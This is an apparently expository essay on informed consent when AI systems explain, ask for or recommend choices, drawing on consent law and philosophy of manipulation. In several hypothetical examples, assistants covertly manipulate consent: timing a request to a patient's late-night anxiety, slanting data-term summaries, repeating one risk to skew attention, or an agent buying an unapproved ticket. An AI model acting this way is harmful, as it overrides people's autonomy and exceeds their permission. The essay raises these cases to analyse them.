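# AI systems that explain and persuade when people must give informed consent

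## What an authorized choice is, and what an AI intermediary does

Informed consent is permission that a capable person gives voluntarily, after learning and understanding what matters about the choice. Surgeons need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they enrol anyone in a study. People give similar permissions outside medicine and research, and AI systems now take part in the process, as three hypothetical cases show. In the first, a surgeon recommends an operation on a patient's spine, and the evening before, a chat assistant on the hospital's website explains the procedure and offers to record the patient's agreement. In the second, a parent installing a homework app for a child reaches a page of data terms, with an assistant that summarizes them. In the third, a user has told an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its user's behalf) to find a flight, and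 now sees a prompt to approve payment for one.

In each case only one person has standing to answer. The surgeon knows far more about spines than the patient does, and the agent may have compared more fares than the user ever will, but neither can give consent for that person. Consent also changes what someone else may do. The surgeon may now operate, the company may collect the child's data, and the agent may spend the user's money. The parent answers for the child, but the standing to answer is still the parent's and not the company's. A choice with these two features is an authorized choice. An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between the person and the party seeking permission, and explains the choice, asks for the answer, or does both. Most current ones run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on text and can hold a conversation.

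The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) analysed what it means to authorize something in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their book on the history and theory of informed consent. A person who authorizes something must knowingly take on some responsibility for it and give someone else the authority to do it. That permission can be broad or narrow. A user who approves one payment of a stated sum gives a narrower permission than one who tells the agent to book whatever looks best under a limit, even if both end up on the same flight. Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish authorization from compliance. A child who submits to a spanking by the school principal gives no permission for it, and a patient who yields to a doctor's order may be in much the same position. People who say yes because somebody asked, pressed or hurried them are complying, however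 much they understood.

They deliberately confined the term "informed consent" to medicine and research. They conceded that it could be stretched to cover withdrawing money or hiring an agent, but they knew of no significant document on the subject that used it that way; contracts and leases use "express written consent" instead. The medical doctrine therefore does not settle what the app company or the payment agent owes anyone. But the same situation arises outside medicine and research, where one person decides whether to give permission and another party usually has most of the information.

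### The parts of informed consent

Writers on informed consent usually divide it into five parts. Disclosure is what the patient hears or reads about the operation, its risks and the alternatives. Comprehension is what the patient has understood, and philosophers disagree about how much of it consent needs. Capacity, or competence, is the ability to make this particular decision at this particular time. Someone may be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one, or may lack capacity during an acute manic phase and have it a month later. Voluntariness is freedom from influence that controls the decision, though where persuasion becomes manipulation is also disputed. The fifth part is the decision itself, which can be a refusal.

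Faden and Beauchamp thought this list was a fair account of what consent rules look for but a poor definition of consent. A physician having a familiar operation can give well-informed consent without anyone disclosing anything. Disclosure is a means to understanding, but people who work with consent every day have often treated it as the whole of consent. The US Supreme Court did so in 1976, when it accepted "the giving of information to the patient" as the meaning of informed consent. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) cites a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of American physicians connected the term with a patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and 9 percent with the patient's making a choice. The confusion matters more once software does the explaining, because disclosure is the part software can supply most easily. An assistant that only produced clear,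 accurate summaries would meet the standard most of those physicians had in mind.

### From Nuremberg to Belmont

*The Nuremberg Code* of 1947 came out of the trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first principle makes voluntary consent essential and requires legal capacity, free choice and "sufficient knowledge and comprehension". It also makes everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment personally responsible for checking the quality of the consent, a duty that "may not be delegated to another with impunity". Leaving the consent conversation to a chatbot conflicts directly with that rule.

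The doctrine for medical treatment came later, from the courts. According to Beauchamp and Faden's companion entry on the history of the idea, the court in the California case *Salgo v. Leland Stanford* added the word "informed" to "consent" in 1957. A patient had lost the use of his legs after doctors injected a substance into his aorta to make it visible on an X-ray, and the doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. The court held that physicians may not withhold facts a patient needs to consent intelligently, or play down known dangers to get consent, but it left them some discretion in how they discuss risk with a frightened patient.

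The Kansas Supreme Court quoted that passage at length in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960). Cobalt radiation after breast cancer surgery had severely injured Irma Natanson's chest, and according to the record before the court, her radiologist had told her nothing about the danger. The judges held that he owed her a reasonable disclosure, but they measured it by what a reasonable medical practitioner would have told a patient in similar circumstances, which left the standard to the profession.

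In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court stopped letting the medical profession set the standard for what doctors must disclose. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk when a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant in deciding. Jerry Canterbury was nineteen and had pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, proposed removing part of a vertebra. By Canterbury's account, Spence did not mention the risk of paralysis, which was about 1 percent. When Canterbury's mother telephoned to ask whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. She signed a consent form after the surgery was over. The next day Canterbury fell from his bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk might deter them from surgery they needed, but the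 court did not accept this as a general reason for withholding it. The ruling won Canterbury only a new trial, and Spence eventually prevailed, according to Canterbury's obituary in Valley News.

Later that year, the Supreme Court of California distinguished two wrongs a doctor can commit when consent fails, in *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972). A surgeon who performs a different operation from the one the patient agreed to commits battery, an unlawful touching. If the surgeon performs the agreed operation but never mentioned an unlikely complication (in this case damage to the spleen, which happens about 5 percent of the time), the surgeon may be negligent. The same distinction applies to AI agents. An agent that buys a ticket other than the one its user approved has acted without permission. If it buys the approved ticket but didn't tell the user it was non-refundable, it had permission, but the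 user was badly informed when giving it.

The Kansas and *Canterbury* tests differ, but both measure what the doctor said. Even when deciding whether disclosure would have changed the outcome, the *Canterbury* court looked mainly to what a prudent person would have decided, because it distrusted the hindsight of an injured patient. This is a sensible way to run a trial, but it means that a court could decide a consent case without learning much about what the patient had understood.

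The *Belmont Report* (1979) made comprehension a duty in its own right. It was written by a national commission that Congress created in 1974, two years after a federal panel reviewed the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service followed Black men with untreated syphilis for decades without telling them what disease they had. The report divides consent to research into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Investigators are responsible for making sure that the person has understood, and this responsibility grows with the risk. An oral or written test of comprehension is sometimes suitable. A rushed or disorganized presentation can spoil a choice even when it includes every fact. The commissioners acknowledged that they could not say precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

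### Two senses of consent

Faden and Beauchamp addressed the confusion between telling and consenting by arguing that "informed consent" names two things. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. They chose the word "substantial" because they rejected the view that real informed consent is an unreachable ideal. The second is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the institution's rules. These may require a signed form, a witness, a minimum age or a day's wait between the request and the procedure.

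Their example of autonomous authorization without effective consent concerns nineteen-year-old twins. Martie, who was born with a single kidney, needs a transplant after a car accident. Carol has expected for years that this might happen, and she agrees to give a kidney after discussing it at length with the transplant team and with friends. But the age of consent to surgery in their state is twenty-one, and their parents, who were in Nepal at the time, sue the hospital for an unauthorized operation on a minor. Carol's decision was fully autonomous, but it was not effective consent because she was below the legal age.

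A North Carolina statute, as it stood when they wrote, provides the reverse case. It treated a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient had not. The form was valid even if nobody had informed the patient, so long as a reasonable person would have agreed if informed. The legal scholar Jay Katz, whom they quote, thought the courts had made informed consent a "cruel hoax".

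Both mismatches can also occur outside medicine. A parent who taps "accept" without opening the data terms may have fully satisfied the app company's procedure while authorizing almost nothing. A user who thinks hard about a purchase but mistypes the bank's security code has made a decision that the bank will not act on.

*Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* argues against separating the two so cleanly, because legally effective consent depends on autonomous authorisation. On one reading it discusses, the law treats anyone who has given valid consent as having decided autonomously, whether or not they did. If so, a rule that accepts signatures given without understanding credits people with decisions they never made, which is worse than setting a low bar. The objection doesn't undermine Faden and Beauchamp's practical observation that people do sign without understanding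 and that their forms are still valid.

They also proposed a way of judging consent rules that suits AI intermediaries well. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer consents that only appear autonomous. No particular percentage of autonomous authorizations makes a set of rules acceptable. The two authors allow that cost, efficiency and patients' welfare can justify rules that fall short, but anyone defending such rules has to make the case for them. A hospital could compare a paper form and a chat assistant on these terms if it could tell the real authorizations from the rest.

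### Explainer, seeker, adviser

An AI intermediary can explain the choice, ask for the person's answer, and recommend an answer. People tend to treat these three jobs as one, and a single chat may include all of them within a minute, but they go wrong in different ways.

Explaining is the most familiar thing an AI intermediary does. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, point out that consent to a clinical trial normally consists of an information sheet, which an ethics board approves in advance, and a conversation, whose content the board leaves largely to the researcher. An LLM could supplement or replace either one. It can answer at any hour and in many languages, and it leaves a transcript. It can also state something false or omit an important fact because the person never asked about it, and no board can approve in advance an answer that the model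 composes on the spot. Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, found 27 studies of digital consent in ordinary care up to June 2024. Eight involved AI, typically to answer patients' questions or draft documents, and the reviewers judged the technology not yet fit for use without medical oversight. Current models are far better than the ones in those studies, but a better model does not remove its operator's interest in what the person decides. The company that wants the child's data may also write the summary of the data terms, and it can slant the summary without saying anything false, by choosing what to put first and what to mention only if asked.

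A system can influence compliance most directly when it asks for the person's answer. Somebody decides when the question appears, how large the two buttons are, and whether the same question returns the next day after a no. A text model has only the person's words, so it can't see the hesitation that a human researcher may notice in a face. Allen and colleagues also worry about people who click through without reading. They recommend that researchers stay as accountable as if they had sought the consent themselves, even when the LLM goes wrong, which is close to the Nuremberg rule. The party that runs a seeker very often wants the permission itself. A trial sponsor needs participants and a merchant needs the sale, so each has a reason to count yeses and tune the system to get more of them.

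Recommending is a normal part of consent. The longer list of elements in Beauchamp and Faden's entry includes the recommendation of a plan, and on their account it makes no difference where a proposal comes from so long as the person authorizes it autonomously. A patient who asks "what would you do?" and then follows the advice has still made the decision. The main concern with an adviser is therefore whose purposes the advice serves. Allen and colleagues allow that an LLM might help people choose in line with their own values and long-term goals, but warn that a drug company might use one to press people into its trial. The person being advised may have no way to tell which is happening. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, imagine a sales robot that reads a customer's face and movements, searches the customer's public social media record and tailors its pitch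 accordingly, with no outward sign of any of it. They doubt that telling people about such techniques would be enough to let them resist. Their argument concerns machines with bodies, which they say provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen, so it applies less strongly to a chat window, although a chatbot could also conceal such techniques.

The flight-booking agent is the awkward case because it nominally works for the person whose permission it seeks. If its developer takes a commission on each booking, the user is getting advice from a party with a stake in their agreeing. The stake doesn't have to be financial. Spence seems to have withheld the one percent risk because he thought his patients needed their operations, and a hospital could build an assistant that withholds risks for the same well-meant reason. Some operators benefit when the person refuses, as an insurer that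 pays for the surgery would.

The number of people who consent doesn't show whether their consent was informed. Allen and colleagues note that enrolment in a trial may rise because more people can reach the consent process or because staff have more time. A rise caused by pressure would look the same in the figures. A signature shows that the rules were met, and a transcript shows what the system told the person. The hospital records the same yes for a patient who weighed a one percent chance of paralysis and a patient who wanted the conversation to be over. Telling informed consent from mere compliance therefore requires other evidence.

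## How much a person must understand before consent counts

Research participants often misunderstand the studies they join, so how much understanding consent requires is a practical question as well as a philosophical one. If participants must understand everything that researchers ought to tell them, a good deal of research goes ahead without valid consent, meaning consent that releases the other party from a duty. Few people in research ethics behave as if they believed this. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich (2021) describe an expert panel that Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked which facts people must understand before joining a biobank, a store of samples and data for later research. The panel agreed on a list, and its members then learned that a third of potential participants had not understood everything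 on it, even after a review and a second test. For each of several items, more than 30 percent of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood it.

The main positions differ on whether consent counts in the following case. A surgeon has recommended removing part of a patient's vertebra, and the patient knows that the surgeon will open her back and cut away bone. The hospital's AI assistant has told her plainly that about one patient in a hundred ends up paralysed, but she has come away thinking the risk is perhaps one in a million. She is a capable adult, nobody has pressured her, and she agrees to the operation.

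### Substantial understanding

Faden and Beauchamp hold that patients autonomously authorize an operation only if they substantially understand its nature and purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. A patient who lacks this understanding has not given morally valid consent, however well the doctor explained the operation.

This leaves open which facts count. David Wendler and Christine Grady appear to require people to understand whatever bears on their interests. Millum and Bromwich read Faden and Beauchamp as instead requiring people to understand whatever they themselves would consider relevant to the decision. On this reading, whether the spinal patient's consent is valid depends on her priorities. If a one percent chance of paralysis would make her hesitate, she has misunderstood something that matters to her, and her consent is invalid. If her pain is so bad that she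 would accept a ten percent chance, the mistake may make no difference. This position gives weight to the patient's own reasons, but it makes the validity of her consent depend on priorities that the surgeon can't see and a standard quiz would not reveal.

### Comprehension as an ideal

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that views of this kind mistake an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard and place the whole responsibility for comprehension on investigators. He first made the case in *The Lancet* in 2003, and Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, sets out its steps. On this account, researchers have a duty to disclose and a duty to obtain voluntary consent. They disclose in the hope that people will understand, but that doesn't make understanding a condition of consent. Requiring understanding would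 stop valuable trials, so the requirement needs a strong justification. The most plausible one is that understanding lets people protect their interests, but participants' clinical interests are already safe in trials that have passed independent review and offer them more direct benefit than risk. Sreenivasan concludes that a capable adult who volunteers for such a trial after proper disclosure gives "perfectly valid" consent, even if they misunderstand its risks. They still need to know what consenting means and roughly what will happen, such as that they will get an injection.

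The spinal patient knows that much, so if the argument extends to surgery, her consent would count provided that a reliable and independent judge had found the operation was in her clinical interest. Her own surgeon is not independent. Even a panel of outside surgeons could judge only her clinical interests, and a patient whose job keeps her on her feet might sensibly prefer chronic pain to a one percent chance of paralysis.

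Bromwich objects that the argument rescues no trials. Most trials add blood draws, scans or biopsies that serve the science but don't benefit the patient, so they lack the favourable balance that Sreenivasan needs. The few exceptions, such as studies that only record the results of ordinary care, don't raise the problem he set out to solve, which is that participants mistake research for care designed around their own needs (the therapeutic misconception). Participants in these studies are right to think they are receiving such care.

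Sreenivasan also suggested that when independent reviewers favour a trial, agreeing without understanding it should be treated the same way as refusing without understanding it. Bromwich replies that someone who refuses without understanding may lose a benefit, but nobody has violated their rights. A doctor who performs an intrusive procedure on someone who agreed without knowing what it was has violated that person's rights. An assistant that checked people's understanding only after they refused would therefore miss the more serious cases, in which people agree without understanding.

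A milder version of Sreenivasan's view survives these objections. Wieten, Blythe and Magnus (2019), in *Informed Consent: A Matter of Aspiration Since 1966 (At Least)*, hold that consent can fulfil its roles while full understanding remains an aspiration. What those roles require depends on the research. A well-supervised biobank may pose almost no risk, while other studies may need to actively draw out patients' preferences.

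### Consent as a waiver

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, start from the rights and obligations that people already have towards one another. Without consent, a surgeon may not cut people open, and a merchant may not take money from their accounts. Consent waives a particular claim of this kind in a controlled way and leaves the others in place. People waive claims by communicating, so consent needs whatever successful communication needs, which one reviewer of the book lists as intelligibility, relevance, accuracy and honesty. But no communication can be fully specific or fully explicit, so consent can't require full information, and more specific consent is not always better. In a passage quoted by Testing Treatments' *Rethinking informed consent*, Manson and O'Neill hope to see the "juggernaut of informed consent requirements" reformed and reduced.

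Manson and O'Neill's view focuses on how people convey information rather than how much they convey. An alphabetical list of forty complications, with paralysis between nausea and pneumonia, could be accurate and still fail to pick out what is relevant. The assistant in the test case did better than that, yet the patient misunderstood. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) places Manson and O'Neill among those who require a meeting of minds, in which the person understands what the other party must disclose about risks and alternatives. On that reading, her consent fails because she did not take in the most important fact. A more lenient reading is that she is waiving her claim against being cut, and she understands that perfectly well.

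### Separating disclosure from understanding

Millum and Bromwich defend a lenient view of understanding with a pair of cases. A researcher offers someone a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In the first case, through no fault of her own, she knows only about A and B. She explains both and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the second case she also knows about C but doesn't disclose it. The two participants understand the same things, yet only the first consent seems valid, so the difference must lie in what the researcher did. By withholding C, she illegitimately controlled the participant's decision, and a kind motive like Spence's would not excuse her.

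Disclosure and understanding are therefore required for different reasons. To avoid controlling the decision, the person seeking consent must disclose, in terms the other person can follow, whatever she knows, has reason to think relevant, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear. Understanding is necessary because without it the person isn't consenting to this particular act. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient thinks the question is about traffic on the highway, his yes is not consent to anything. He must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is permitting. On this view, valid consent does not require knowing the risks, because it makes sense to say that someone agreed to an injection without knowing its risks.

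The spinal patient's consent is therefore valid on Millum and Bromwich's account. Their closest example is Billy, who is joining an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window, barely skims the form and asks nothing, but he knows that surgeons will open his skull and implant something. Millum and Bromwich agree that enrolling him seems wrong. The form and the doctor may have been too technical, in which case disclosure failed. Or researchers may have a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. They recommend sometimes testing people's understanding for this reason. A hospital that operated on the spinal patient without correcting her mistake might fail in its duty of care, but it would not violate her rights.

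The pair of cases does not quite establish this. The participant in the first case understands her situation accurately, including the warning about unknown risks. The spinal patient has a false belief about a danger that her surgeon could explain in one sentence. One can consistently accept consent given under shared uncertainty and reject consent based on a mistake someone could correct.

Dougherty gives a stronger counterexample. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter. A medic can move the refugee now, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers, with a 10 percent risk that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic could also prop up the structure with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, and the medic can convey only the option of moving, using gestures. The refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has disclosed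 everything possible and the refugee knows what is about to happen, but Dougherty argues that this consent is not valid because the refugee does not know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. People must know that major risks and benefits exist, roughly how large they are, and what else they could choose.

Millum and Bromwich could answer that the thumbs-up is valid consent and that the medic also owes the refugee a duty of care. Both sides would tell the medic to consider the refugee's interests. They would still disagree about whether the thumbs-up itself can justify a move that goes against those interests, and it is hard to believe that it can.

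By Dougherty's standard, the spinal patient has misjudged the rough size of a major risk. But his principle stops the surgeon from relying on her consent only if the surgeon knows that she gave it because she misjudged the risk. An AI intermediary makes it harder to claim not to have known. If she typed "so basically never" and the hospital stored the transcript, the hospital had evidence of her mistake.

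### Research in an emergency

Patients in many medical emergencies are not much better placed than the refugee. Kaye (2020), writing from an obstetrics department in Uganda, concludes in *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* that understanding is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for valid consent and may compete with other values. Illness, worry, pain and medication can all impair a woman's comprehension during an obstetric emergency. Conditions such as obstructed labour and severe bleeding after birth exist only as emergencies, so researchers can't study them in calmer circumstances. Excluding everyone who fails to understand could deny these patients a fair chance to take part in research and leave doctors without data to improve their care. Many people also decide before they hear the details, and Kaye treats such decisions as expressions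 of their own values.

Kaye is more cautious in the rest of the paper, saying that participants need to understand that the trial addresses an uncertainty, that it is an experiment, and that they may not benefit. Kaye even states that consent in an emergency requires understanding the purpose, benefits, risks and alternatives. The clearest concession is that participants need to understand only the basics of randomization, the assignment of treatments by chance. These passages support lowering the requirement for understanding but not removing it.

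Kaye's points about fairness and missing evidence are good reasons to permit some emergency research, but they don't turn a signature given in confusion into consent. An action can be permissible even if no one has validly consented to it. In Dougherty's example, the medic may be justified in moving the refugee, but the justification comes from the refugee's best interests, as it would if the refugee were unconscious.

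Researchers can't simply use the medic's justification, though, because a trial is partly meant to benefit future patients and usually adds procedures that do nothing for the present one. Enrolling a woman who is bleeding heavily and can't follow the explanation needs its own defence, which might include independent review, very little added risk, and the unfairness of leaving patients like her without evidence. If she refuses, that should still carry weight. Dougherty argues that people can refuse effectively with less understanding than they need to consent.

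### Decisions that lean on others

The positions so far concern what the person knows individually. Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, argue that much of what people know is spread across other people. In a couple, one partner may remember the birthdays and the other the bills. In experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues, people thought they understood how everyday mechanisms worked until they had to explain them. Keil interprets this to mean that they had been counting other people's knowledge as their own. Wilkinson and Levy extend the point to values. Someone can be sincerely committed to equality but rely on others to work out what it requires.

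Their argument for "scaffolded" autonomy follows from this. An autonomous decision expresses the person's own values, but people usually need trusted others to help make those values precise enough to apply to a hard choice. A consent process that excludes those others can therefore make the decision less the patient's own. They recommend that doctors ask patients whom they have talked to about big decisions in the past, and how they want to make this one. Some patients will want only the facts, while others will ask the doctor to decide, which the model allows.

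This means that failing a quiz need not invalidate the spinal patient's consent. Her sister may be a nurse who understands the risk and has weighed it with her. But if nobody she relies on knows the right figure either, she has no scaffold. Her deference must also be apt, which for Wilkinson and Levy means relying on people who share her values and respect her enough to listen. They admit that the same relative may support one patient and pressure another, and that professionals rarely know a patient well enough to tell.

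In psychological studies, people claim to know more about a subject when they hear that others in their community know about it, or when they have internet access. A patient with a knowledgeable assistant on her phone might likewise feel well informed without having asked it anything.

### Relying on an AI's judgment

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose that LLMs could serve as scaffolds. A model could help patients work out how their values apply to a treatment, help them explain the options to their families, and answer the small questions that people hesitate to ask a busy doctor. A physician would start the process and do the final check.

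One objection is that responsible use of a complex technology requires active checking, which conflicts with the automatic trust needed for it to be a real extension of someone's thinking. One reply is that people already combine the two. They trust their memories by default but notice when one seems fuzzy, and skilled users develop a similar sense for when a machine's output needs checking. Patients could compare an AI model's answers with what they already know and with their doctor's advice.

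This answer works better for the physician than for the patient. A physician who reviews many of these conversations can learn where the model goes wrong. A patient deciding about her first spinal operation has no such experience, and the model's wrong answers may read as fluently as its right ones. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson acknowledge the danger of automation bias, the tendency to give computer-generated advice too much weight.

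Wilkinson and Levy list the signs that people use, often without noticing, to decide whether to trust a speaker: the speaker's competence, the speaker's attitude towards them, agreement with others, and the plausibility of what is said. Competence may be easier to establish for an AI than for a surgeon, because independent testers can ask the AI a standard set of a thousand questions. Agreement is harder to judge, because two assistants built on the same model don't give independent opinions. Attitude is the hardest to judge, because an assistant can sound equally warm whether its operator wants patients to be well informed or wants more of them to agree to surgery.

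Doctors have financial interests too. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson point to studies in which even small gifts from industry affected prescribing, and to payment systems that reward doctors for doing more. They see an advantage for LLMs because auditors can examine how a model presents survival and mortality figures across many conversations. The advantage is real, but it helps patients only if the auditor is independent and the operator must act on the results.

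A person may reasonably rely on an AI for facts, much as they would on a trusted doctor, if independent testers have found it reliable on that kind of question, the person knows who runs it and what the operator gains if they consent, and they can reach a human who is accountable for errors. Relying on it for the decision itself is harder to justify. The AI would have to base its choice on what the patient cares about, and she may still be working that out. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson worry that the order and framing of the AI's questions could suggest a particular trade-off between longevity and quality of life. A doctor who chooses for a patient must also answer for the choice, but an AI can't, so its operator would have to.

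### Choosing not to know

Dougherty argues that patients who don't want to hear the figures can still give valid consent. A patient who chooses not to take in information that the surgeon has properly offered can't complain later that she didn't know it. People who tick a box without reading the terms accept responsibility in the same way, as long as the terms are of reasonable length. Someone who tries to understand and fails can also agree to go ahead and accept the risk.

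Dougherty argues that a person can accept a risk without knowing what might go wrong, as long as she knows that something might, and roughly how likely and how bad it would be. This answers the objection that it may seem impossible to accept a risk one doesn't understand, since a novice diver who has no idea that deep water exerts pressure can hardly accept the dangers of pressure. It also means that the right not to know doesn't cover the existence and rough size of major risks. The spinal patient could validly consent if she stopped the surgeon's explanation after hearing that there was a small chance of a permanent and very serious injury, but not if she refused to learn that the operation was dangerous at all.

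Patients who ask not to hear the risks pose more of a problem for Faden and Beauchamp's position. A patient's decision not to know can be fully autonomous, but the consent that follows lacks the understanding that autonomous authorization requires. In Dougherty's account of the literature, waiver is an exception to the rule that consent must be informed. Millum and Bromwich have less of a problem, because they hold that valid consent doesn't require the patient to understand the risks, and a patient who asks not to hear them presumably no longer expects to be told.

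The parent installing the homework app has a weaker case than the patient for declining information, because the risk falls mainly on the child. Choosing not to read the data terms is a poor justification for exposing someone else to that risk. An operator also cannot hide the risks behind a "tell me more" button and then treat everyone who didn't press it as having waived the information. On Dougherty's account, people are responsible for their ignorance only after the other party has met its duty to disclose.

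### What an AI intermediary would have to secure

To meet Faden and Beauchamp's standard, the hospital's assistant would have to find out what the spinal patient cares about and make sure she understands the relevant facts. If paralysis matters to her, the assistant could not accept her consent while she still believed the risk was one in a million. Dougherty's standard would require it to correct that belief for any patient, since everyone needs to know the rough size of a major risk.

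Sreenivasan would ask for less from the conversation. The assistant would have to disclose the facts clearly, obtain a voluntary yes and make sure the patient knew in outline what the surgeon would do. Someone independent of the hospital would also have to judge that the operation was in her interest. Manson and O'Neill would require honest, intelligible and relevant communication about the particular claim she was waiving. The flight-booking agent would come close to meeting this standard if it asked its user to approve one fare from one airline, stated the conditions that mattered, and then bought that fare on those conditions. Wilkinson and Levy would want the assistant to encourage the patient to talk to her sister and to leave time for her to do so.

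Millum and Bromwich would require the assistant to make sure the patient knew that she was giving consent, how to refuse and what the surgeon would do. Its operator would also have to disclose all the relevant information it had that she would reasonably expect to hear. They also argue that researchers risk exerting illegitimate control if they keep using explanations they know people don't understand when better ones are available. An operator with thousands of transcripts could find out that patients regularly read "one in a hundred" as "never". If it knew of a clearer wording and did not use it, it could no longer claim to have met its duty to disclose.

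## When persuasion becomes manipulation, and whether persuasive skill threatens autonomy

A patient can understand an operation and still agree to it because somebody steered her, so consent has to be voluntary as well as informed. Voluntary consent doesn't rule out every influence on the decision. A surgeon who lays out the evidence for operating is using rational persuasion, because the patient can inspect the evidence and reject it. Threatening to withdraw a patient's pain medication unless she agrees is coercion. Most writers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, and many treat deception, which is deliberately causing a false belief, as a form of manipulation.

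The tactics people call manipulative are hard to cover with one definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging, threats to sulk, and making people doubt their own judgement. Some trick the person, while others only apply pressure. The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and revised it in 2026, also defends one of the rival definitions.

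### Influence the person can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decision covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person doesn't notice it and couldn't easily notice it. Manipulation may cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to their autonomy.

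This definition fits an assistant that has learned from a patient's messages that she is most anxious late at night. It asks for her agreement at 11 p.m., with an accurate reminder of how bad her pain could become. She can see the question and the reminder, but she doesn't know that the assistant chose that hour because she would be most vulnerable then.

Open pressure is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the philosopher Anne Barnhill's case of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing, but most people would call it manipulation. Defenders of the view can reply that if the daughter could have resisted, she knowingly acted on a bad reason, and if she couldn't, her father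 coerced her. This reply has some force, because people can allow for pressure they can see. But as Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics*, nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips often work on people who know exactly what is happening.

Klenk's second objection is that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. A car salesman tells a buyer to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see him in the more expensive model. If the buyer sees through this, the hidden-influence view implies that the salesman did not manipulate him, although the salesman did the same thing he would have done to a less alert buyer. Klenk worries that governments would then teach the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them. An AI company could exploit the same gap with a notice saying "this assistant may try to persuade you".

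### Influence that causes a mistake

In 1996, Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. These ideals include having true beliefs, feeling emotions that fit the situation, and paying most attention to what matters most for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by lying to him, and also by stirring up suspicions that nothing justifies.

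The point about attention helps in judging software. Suppose a hospital's assistant mentions one rare danger of refusing surgery in every answer, whatever the patient asks. Each sentence is true, and the patient could scroll up and count the mentions. If she ends up giving that danger far more weight than it deserves, and the assistant's operator intended this, then on Noggle's account the operator has manipulated her.

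Nagging is harder for Noggle to explain. Parents who give in to a child's tenth request for ice cream may believe nothing false and feel nothing inappropriate. In 2025 Noggle revised the theory to cover such cases, defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Giving in to pressure against one's better judgement now counts as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this claim may not convince everyone. A parent who accepts the homework app's data terms on the twentieth prompt, because the prompts will otherwise never stop, may have weighed the nuisance correctly and so made no mistake, even though the company wore the parent down.

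Supporters of this approach also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own, so a surgeon who sincerely thinks terror is the right response to a one percent risk of paralysis doesn't manipulate patients by terrifying them. Other philosophers use an objective standard. That would suit an auditor of an AI system better, because the auditor wouldn't have to work out what the system considers appropriate. But the auditor would have to decide how much fear such a risk warrants.

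### Influence that ignores reasons

On Klenk's account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons for doing so. They may still care whether those reasons exist. A salesman can be sure that the car suits the buyer and still manipulate him, if he would have used the same pitch whether or not it helped the buyer see why.

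This fits systems that learn by trial and error. The Stanford entry describes an algorithm that tries different layouts, notifications and content and keeps whatever increases the behaviour its owner wants. Because nobody may have intended to mislead anyone, some philosophers conclude that such a system manipulates only in a loose sense, while others say manipulation does not require intent. Klenk would ask why the system kept a given message. In his example, a meditation app's push notifications are manipulative if the designers chose them to raise use of the app and would have kept them even if they gave users no reason to meditate. The same question applies to a consent assistant. If the developer rewarded it only for completed forms, the training selected its wording without regard to patients' reasons.

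A drawback of Klenk's account, as he admits, is that it counts a great deal of ordinary selling as manipulation. The company behind the flight-booking agent might test ten payment prompts and find that a clear, accurate summary of the refund terms gets the most approvals. The summary gives users exactly the information they need, but the company would have used a cartoon dog if that had sold more tickets, so on Klenk's account it is manipulating them. Klenk accepts such results because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. That is consistent, but the label alone doesn't show whether a particular user's approval was sound. It does identify a company that could easily switch to a prompt that doesn't inform users.

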